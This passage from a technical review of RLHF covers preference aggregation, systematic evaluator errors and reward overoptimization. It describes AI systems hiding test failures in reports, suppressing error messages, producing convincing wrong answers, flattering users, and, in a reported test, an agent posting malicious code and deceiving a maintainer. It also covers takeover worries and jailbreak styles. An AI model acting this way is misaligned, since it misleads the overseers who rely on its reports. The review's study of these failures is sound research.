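with high probability, where $c$ and $C$ are constants. The clusters must be far enough apart and training must stop early. The tolerable flip rate approaches one half as $N$ grows. For 512 dimensions, the exponential is about $e^{-102}$ if $\gamma = 2$ but only 0.47 if $\gamma = 1/8$, so loose clusters get almost no guarantee.

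The first training steps move the policy in the average direction that the labels indicate. Random flips shrink this average without changing its expected direction. Chance differences in which labels flip can still change the actual direction, but this effect shrinks as $N$ grows. Stopping early also prevents the policy from memorising individual wrong labels. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the expected risk rises almost linearly to one half.

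Im and Li then trained Llama models on statements that express particular attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated more flipped labels on statements about acausal trade (deals between parties that cannot communicate) than on statements about removing safety precautions. Its internal representations of the two answers were 18.3 units apart for acausal trade and 5.1 for safety precautions. An instruction-tuned version separated the answers further and tolerated noise best, while a smaller model did worst on both. These tasks are much simpler than judging long responses. Each prompt also had one right answer, so every flipped label was an error.

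### Disagreement that is not error

People may also choose differently because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the evaluator is or which instructions they followed. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against a randomly drawn alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs, and no restriction on the scores.

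Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest loss, a small change to one response's score cannot improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn alternative. The right side is the Borda count of $y$. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for $y$, which rises with the score $r(y)$, so the response with the higher count must have the higher score. Random flips move every count towards one half by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

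Suppose 55% of evaluators rank three responses A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A wins both of its comparisons with 55%, so its Borda count is 0.55. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, which averages 0.725. C's count is 0.225. The fitted score of B is 0.53 above A's, and that of C is 0.99 below A's:

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
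| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

A majority of evaluators prefers response A to each of the other two responses, but the reward model ranks B first. If the starting model gives all three equally often, training against this reward model with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ produces a policy that gives B about 200 times as often as A.

B is a defensible choice because it is everyone's first or second preference, while 45% of people like A least. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability, and note the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

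The influence of C is harder to defend. If C makes up less than a tenth of the responses drawn for comparison, A comes first instead, even though the evaluators' preferences are the same. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so these proportions can be an accident of sampling. Data cleaning can also change the winner. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Evaluators can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely rank C above B, B's count drops to 0.45 and A comes first.

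Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. A minority needs that information badly, but training on everyone's choices removes it. The researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. A method can recover the ranking if the disagreement behaves like random error, meaning that hidden context adds an independent random amount, from the same well-behaved distribution, to the value of each response.

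### Overruling a unanimous preference

If training can give each response any score, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses.

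Training can reverse a preference that every evaluator shares. In a small example, four responses have detail and politeness levels of (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 1.01). Sixty percent of evaluators value detail and politeness equally. The other 40% also like politeness, but dislike detail twice as much as they like politeness. Everyone therefore prefers the fourth response to the third. If all six pairs are equally common, minimising the loss gives detail a weight of about 0.29 and politeness a weight of about −0.07, so the third response scores higher than the fourth. The negative weight improves the fit on the other five pairs, and the third and fourth responses differ too little in politeness for their pair to outweigh that improvement.

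Ge and colleagues construct a voting rule that always respects unanimous preferences. It also respects the majority's ranking when a weighted sum can represent that ranking. Real reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, which gives them more freedom. However, Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later showed the same failure in richer models.

### How much average benefit can be lost

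Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of ignoring strength of preference. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a number $\eta$ sets how reliably the choice follows the values. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

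$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. If people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, $\eta$ is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

Suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, but the majority chooses the other response only 61% of the time because its preference is weak. When the two groups' choices are pooled, every comparison splits about evenly, as if everyone were indifferent. But A has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other response.

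For RLHF without a KL penalty, the distortion at this value of $\eta$ is at most 5.5. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$ when the policy must stay close to its starting model. In their example, most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but scores the two responses that the policy has to choose between less accurately.

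*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with a cap on the fitted rewards. According to the summary in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), distortion grows only in proportion to $\eta$ if both responses in each comparison come from the starting model. The exponential loss therefore seems to be mainly a coverage problem, which developers can reduce by collecting comparisons on the right responses. The limit of 2.34 remains because single comparisons lack the information needed to avoid it.

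Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit however developers choose the pairs. It looks for a policy whose responses would win at least half of all comparisons against any other policy's, rather than giving each response a single score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the voting rule behind it, partly because Borda count can overrule a majority. In the three-response example, Nash learning would always give A, so 45% of people would get the response they like least. It chooses randomly among responses only when no single response beats all the others.

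### Keeping the disagreement

One alternative is to learn several rewards. The shared reward features of Barreto and colleagues, for example, let a developer fit a separate score for each user. Halpern and colleagues instead fit a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the observed shares. In the three-response example, two models with weights of 55% and 45% would match them. A system could then show both preferred answers or ask the user which they want. Learning such a set requires more than one comparison per person, but Halpern and colleagues report that two can be enough under mild conditions.

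Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which some labels favoured the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to get around safety training. Using the lowest 1% of the distributional model's scores for each response reduced this to 13%, but also reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. Ranking responses by their lowest scores suits cases where one of the conflicting aims is safety. It would not favour the Pell Grant advice, which most users rate slightly below the alternatives.

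The spread of scores is also hard to learn from comparisons. When a reward model gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change its predictions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels for single responses, such as good, normal or bad.

All these methods assume that evaluators have preferences to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should check that these preferences exist before personalising anything. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between AI responses and then justified their choices. On 200 occasions, Wu secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they did not notice 91% of the time.

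Asking the same person about the same pair again, after they have forgotten their first answer, would help separate these cases. Someone with a firm preference and a 20% chance of slipping each time would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, while someone with no preference would do so 50% of the time. The test would not catch a person who misreads the response the same way both times.

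## What training learns when labels are wrong in a regular way

Suppose a user states a false belief, one response agrees with it, another corrects it, and 62% of evaluators prefer the one that agrees. A single label is right 38% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent labels is right less than 1% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the wrong verdict more likely.

A label error is systematic when it recurs with some property of the case, such as length, flattery or a fact the evaluator cannot see. High overall accuracy can hide such errors. Suppose 4% of prompts contain a false belief, and evaluators choose the wrong response on three quarters of those and nowhere else. Their labels are 97% correct, but a policy trained hard on them will agree with nearly every false belief. If the same 3% of errors fell at random, the majority of labels would still favour the better response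 in every clear-cut pair.

### Goals that no number of labels can separate

Let $r$ be the true value of a response and $b$ the recurring error, so that evaluators choose by the Bradley–Terry model applied to $r + b$. Now imagine other evaluators who really do value $r + b$ and make no such error. They would give every possible label with the same probability, so for any dataset

$$P(\text{labels} \mid \text{goal } r,\ \text{error } b) = P(\text{labels} \mid \text{goal } r+b,\ \text{no error})$$

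Both explanations give the labels the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the labels don't change the odds between them. A developer who thought the two equally likely before collecting a million labels should still think so afterwards. ERM fits the sum $r + b$ in either case, because only that sum affects the loss.

This can happen without any carelessness. Suppose a coding agent writes a program, runs a test and sends a report to an evaluator, who sees only the report.

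| What happened | What the report says | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The test passed | "Done" | 1 |
| The test failed and the agent admits it | "One test failed" | 0 |
| The test failed and the agent omits it | "Done" | −2 |

The program fails its test 40% of the time, and the starting model omits one failure in six, so one "done" report in ten follows an unreported failure. An evaluator who knows this values a "done" report at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 and prefers it to an admitted failure 67% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 0.7 between the two reports.

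After a failed test, the policy can still earn that extra 0.7 by writing "done". With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy's odds of omitting the failure are $e^7$, or about 1,100, times the starting model's. If the agent's programming doesn't improve, training has these effects:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the agent omits | 17% | 99.5% |
| "Done" reports that hide a failure | 10% | 40% |
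| Average learned reward | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Average true value | 0.47 | −0.20 |

The evaluator's average estimate was exactly right for the starting model. It became wrong because training changed how often a "done" report hid a failure. Fresh labels would help if the evaluator knew that 40% of these reports now hide a failure, but the evaluator cannot learn that by reading them.

The labels also provide very little information about the evaluator's goal. They show only that 0.9 times the value of a success plus 0.1 times the value of a hidden failure equals 0.7. Values of 1 and −2 satisfy this equation, but so do 0.5 and 2.5, which would make a hidden failure the best outcome.

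### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem in general. In their model, a sequence of events $s$ has a true value $G(s)$, but the evaluator sees only an observation $o(s)$. From it they form a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about which events $s'$ took place, and they choose according to the expected value under that belief. If the same events always produce the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns

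$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

up to a constant. The evaluator overestimates a sequence by $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ or underestimates it by $E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. In the coding example, they overestimate each hidden failure by 2.7 and underestimate each success by 0.3.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with the one that has the highest true value. A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more on average than they do the best policy, and it also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate it less on average but its true value is lower. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but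 they have no time to plan what comes next.

They prove that when RLHF goes wrong in this setting, at least one of these must occur. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as evaluators see it. For every policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

where the bars denote averages. Suppose that RLHF's favourite policy is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy is not among RLHF's favourites. The favourite then looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be larger. Either $\bar E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification. The result also covers DPO.

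Which failure occurs can depend on how suspicious the evaluator is. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can install graphics software normally or with a command that suppresses error messages. If evaluators too readily assume that a log without errors means the installation succeeded, the agent learns to suppress errors. In another example, a successful installation produces no message by default, and evaluators suspect that the agent skipped the installation. The agent then learns to print long logs that evaluators don't want to read.

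A developer who knows what evaluators saw and believed can sometimes recover the true goal from their choices. Lang and colleagues show that the choices determine the goal, up to a constant, exactly when every other change to the goal would alter the expected value of some observation relative to another. Only changes that can be expressed as a sum of rewards for individual states count. The long-log example meets this condition, but the error-suppression example does not, for the same reason that the coding agent's labels could not be used to distinguish a success from a hidden failure.

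The researchers also ran four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. If the condition holds, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the goal. But real evaluators' beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has a full description of them.

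Showing evaluators the missing fact in some comparisons may be easier. An evaluator who reads the test log would prefer an admitted failure to a hidden one 88% of the time, which is enough to recover the value of −2. But the developer has to keep these labels separate from the others or give them more weight. If the developer fits the reward model to all the labels together with equal weight, the hidden failure scores higher until evaluators have read the log in about 31% of such comparisons, even if the reward model's input includes every log.

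### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real evaluators. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to general chat preferences. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This rule imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study.

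Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The researchers checked the evaluators' verdicts against gold labels (judgements they treated as correct).

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
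|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. When the trained story model defended a wrong answer, its arguments contained more plausible invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests. Training on true correctness instead improved the models, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

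Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind the story results and found that the reward models never saw the story. The policy saw only its opening, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only judge whether an argument sounded good. When they reran the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full story for both, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance.

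Wen's team told the critics that limited information was part of a realistic design. Limited information is an example of the problem that Lang and colleagues describe, and evaluators who could read the story still approved more wrong answers. But a developer would normally give a reward model the text it needs, so the story results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming results are stronger evidence because, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, the reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment or the human study.

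### Evaluators who prefer agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false, comes partly from the labels. Sharma and others (2024) analysed preference data and found that evaluators favoured responses matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this preference makes a trained policy more sycophantic.

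When a prompt contains a false belief, evaluators can compare each response that agrees with it to each response that corrects it. If $P$ is the share of evaluators who prefer the agreeing response in a pair, the average of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ over all pairs measures their bias towards agreement. When the Bradley–Terry model fits and labels are unlimited, this equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. If the difference is positive, a small amount of optimisation increases sycophancy.

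The learned reward can favour correction even when most evaluators prefer the agreeing response in most pairs, because a few agreeing responses that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if 60% of evaluators prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs and only 1% do in a tenth, the average log-odds of preferring it are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

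The effect also depends on the starting model and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.3 higher than every correcting one. A model that agrees with a false belief 20% of the time would do so 25% of the time after training at $\beta = 1$, and 83% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A model that starts at 1% would reach 1.3% at $\beta = 1$ and 17% at $\beta = 0.1$.

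Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

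The paper also derives the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief. This requires detecting endorsement and knowing which beliefs are false, and the preference labels provide neither. Checking whether evaluators agree may not help either, because shared working conditions can bias many of them in the same direction (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

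Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They have not tested this, but a chatbot's users do rate responses to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

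OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that GPT‑4o's sycophancy came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

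The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and measured their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. These users liked the model, as one would expect if training had optimised it for users' approval. The model also did well on automated tests, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results. It has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measured results are good.

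### How serious are regular errors?

One reason for optimism is that neural networks tolerate a lot of label noise. They can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. If the same is true of large language models, biased ratings should make them somewhat worse but not dangerous.

In a 2022 list of reasons to believe that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of that view, wrote that people who rate outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" rather than random noise. A system that learns faithfully from their ratings therefore learns the errors too. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised those ratings would kill the raters.

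The digit result is consistent with the first part of his argument, because it holds only while the correct label is more common than any other label. If labellers usually read handwritten sevens as ones, the network would learn to do the same, however accurate the other labels were.

A model can learn an error more easily when the error can be described compactly. Suppose 3% of 100,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, a model can reproduce them only by memorising which labels are wrong, and that takes about 19,000 bits. If they all follow the rule "prefer the response that agrees with the user", one short sentence describes them. Training methods that discourage memorising, such as stopping early, will keep a model from learning many of the random errors but few of the regular ones.

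*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of both in a reward model trained on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. The model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, so it had not simply copied its labels. In the pairs where it disagreed with people both before and after training on this dataset, a GPT-4 model agreed with the human label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model had agreed with people both times. Many of the labels in the first group were probably mistakes or close calls, although the two models may also share preferences that people do not. But the reward model still gave extra reward for eloquence, and rewriting responses in a more positive tone often made it disagree with people more.

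Yudkowsky is therefore right that models learn regular errors in training, but his conclusion also requires that training come close to maximising the ratings and that the highest-rated behaviour be catastrophic. Current methods mostly reinforce responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. These commonly include flattery, but extremely rarely threats or bribes to an evaluator. The measured harm so far is also limited. Most of Shapira's prompts favoured correction, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days.

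It could do so because the flattery was visible to anyone who used the model. Wen and colleagues point out that a convincing error can also mislead developers who spot-check outputs, since they are human evaluators too. Pretraining also teaches a model a great deal about how people judge, so more capable models may exploit errors in that judgement more easily. The labels alone do not determine how far a model relies on predicting the evaluator on new questions.

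Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is much more worried than these results alone would justify. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he spoke in Toronto in November 2026 of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In Field's paraphrase, he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, are concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

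His main example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, hid what it had done and used a false identity to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was acceptable. The episode falls outside the analysis by Lang and colleagues, which assumes that what evaluators see depends only on what happened, and so leaves out agents that directly shape the evidence. It is not evidence that human ratings taught the agent to deceive.

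Christiano expects better graders to help for only the next few generations of models, according to the interview summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He also thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. For the coding agent, a better grader is someone who reads the test log, but that person must also understand the log and have reason to believe the agent has not altered it.

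## What happens when a model is optimised against a learned reward

Training a policy against a learned reward model can go badly even if evaluators make no mistakes and the reward model is almost always right about new responses from the starting model. Training shifts the policy towards the responses that score highest, and some of those may be so rare from the starting model that no evaluator has labelled them.

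Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of gold labels. They fitted other reward models, most of them much smaller, to 90,000 of its choices and optimised policies against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score that the policy was trained on kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning was close to

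$$d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and has vanished by $d = e^{a/b}$. In terms of KL divergence, the best place to stop is therefore about 14% of the way to the point where training has undone all its benefit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Doing without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

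Simple random error cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus an independent, normally distributed error. Choosing outputs with high learned scores then selects partly for positive errors, so the gold score rises more slowly than the learned score (half as fast if the gold score and the error have equal variance), but it never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors in their reward models must be of some other kind.

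### How small the error has to be

Could a low enough error on the labelled data rule this out? Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, answer this question mathematically. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts and responses on which developers train the reward model, $r$ the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that maximises the average learned reward. $D$ is safe for an error $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $\kappa$ if, for every possible $\hat r$ and every such $\hat\pi$,

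$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{|\hat r - r|}{\text{range of } r}\right] \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{V_{\max} - V(\hat\pi)}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}} < \kappa$$

The fraction on the right is the regret, scaled so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1.

Their first theorem shows that if $D$ gives every prompt and response some probability, however small, then for any regret limit above zero, a small enough average error in the learned reward makes $D$ safe. As the average error approaches zero, the learned reward must approach the true one everywhere, and eventually both have the same best policies.

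The required error, however, is tiny. They prove that $D$ is safe if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{\sqrt 2}\; D_{\min}\,\kappa$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest case. The factor $c$ is at most 1 and depends on how much policies can differ in average reward. If the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the permitted error is below about 7 in 100 million.

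To see why, suppose that one response to a single prompt is worse than the best one by a tenth of the reward's range and has a probability of one in a million. Overrating it by slightly more than that tenth adds about one ten-millionth to the average error, but the policy then gives this response every time and has a regret of 0.1. The bound is therefore close to the best possible, and Fluri and colleagues show that it is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$.

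By the rule of three, confirming an error this low would take about 42 million checks against the true reward with no mistakes. A probability of one in a million is ordinary for a single text response. A response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has about that probability, and most responses are much longer.

### When low error is not enough

A developer can achieve some error and wants to know whether it is low enough. Fluri and colleagues prove that $D$ is unsafe if there is a policy with regret of at least $\kappa$ whose responses have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$. The proof constructs a reward model that gives those responses the top score and matches the true reward everywhere else. The bad policy maximises this learned reward, even though the reward model's average error is below $\varepsilon$.

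Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot whose reward model has learned to favour refusing requests such as how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. If the cat-emoji answers make up one in 10,000 training cases, giving all of them the highest possible score adds at most 0.01% to the reward model's average error. A policy trained against that reward model could learn to answer dangerous requests in the cat-emoji style.

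Adding cat-emoji examples to the data would fix the problem for that style but not for the others. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies whose responses do not overlap, no data distribution is safe. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a thousand harmful styles are enough, because their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one style makes up no more than 0.1%.

A KL penalty does not remove the problem. The best penalised policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a high enough score can make up for any rarity. Suppose every ordinary response scores 0 and the starting model gives one bad response with probability $p$. The trained policy gives that response half the time if its score is about $\beta\ln(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that score is 1.4 when $p$ is one in a million and 2.8 when $p$ is one in a trillion. So a bad response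 that is a million times less likely to appear among the labelled cases needs only twice the score to become just as common after training.

Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for standard RLHF with comparisons between the starting model's own responses. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the starting model assigns a low enough probability to some bad response. They expect this to hold for real language models, which concentrate their probability on a small fraction of possible responses. They also prove a positive result for training with a penalty, but it guarantees only that the policy will be better than the starting model if the error is small enough.

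All of these negative results describe a worst case. A data distribution counts as unsafe if it allows even one bad reward model, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri notes in a summary that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and treats the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The results may help explain jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training), but they do not show how many jailbreaks arise this way.

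The theorems also assume that training finds the policy with the highest score. Reinforcement learning will not find a one-in-a-trillion response unless more common ones lead towards it. The practical risk is therefore smaller than the theorems allow, but more thorough optimisation would narrow the gap.

### How the loss grows

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much true reward a developer loses by training on an imperfect reward. Let $N = \hat r - r$ be the reward model's error on a response, and let $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ now be the best penalised policies for the true and the learned reward. For a single prompt, their formula simplifies to

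$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\big(r,\; e^{N/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{N/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance measures whether the exponentiated error tends to be high where the true reward is high. If the error is independent of quality, the covariance is zero and no true reward is lost. For example, optimising against a reward model that overrates British spelling equally in good and bad answers changes the spelling but not the quality. The loss comes from errors that favour worse responses, and their effect grows exponentially as the error increases or $\beta$ decreases.

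Suppose half of a starting model's responses are good (a true reward of 1), one in a thousand is harmful (−1), and the rest are useless (0). The reward model scores every response correctly except the harmful ones, which it scores at 2. Its average error over the starting model's responses is only 0.003 points.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Harmful responses | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
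|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | −0.96 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises and then collapses, much like the curve Gao and colleagues measured. The loss relative to training on the true reward grows from 0.007 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.45 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 1.96 at $\beta = 0.1$, close to its maximum of 2. The loss depends just as much on the size of the reward model's error. If the reward model had scored the harmful response at 1, the same as a good one, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ would be only 0.004.

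Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss, which is proportional to the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting model's responses. In the worst case the constant in front is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2B/\beta}$$

where $B$ is the largest score, positive or negative. In the example $B$ is 2, so the constant is 55 at $\beta = 1$ and about $2\times10^{18}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. A bound that large tells a developer nothing about a lightly penalised policy.

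The paper points out that the Bradley–Terry loss does not limit $N$. If a response wins every comparison in the data, raising its score always lowers the loss a little, so the labels set no upper limit on that score.

These formulas describe a perfectly optimised policy. In the paper's experiments on summarisation and safety, DPO and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms gained much less reward than the theory allows for the same KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to the limit but needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the largest KL divergence. The paper includes no experiments on reward hacking, so the formula for the loss rests on its proof and on earlier measurements such as Gao's.

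### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Arithmetic and programming tasks make it easier to study which reward errors harm a policy, because a program can often compute or closely approximate the true reward. Researchers can train a policy with a faulty checker and measure how the faults affect the policy's true accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such faults and concludes that the rate of errors matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce them.

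Random errors are the mildest case. A checker's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. If neither depends on anything else about the answer, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones has $J = 0.5$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common training method that compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same prompt. In their simplified model, the share $p$ of wrong answers changes at the rate

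$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

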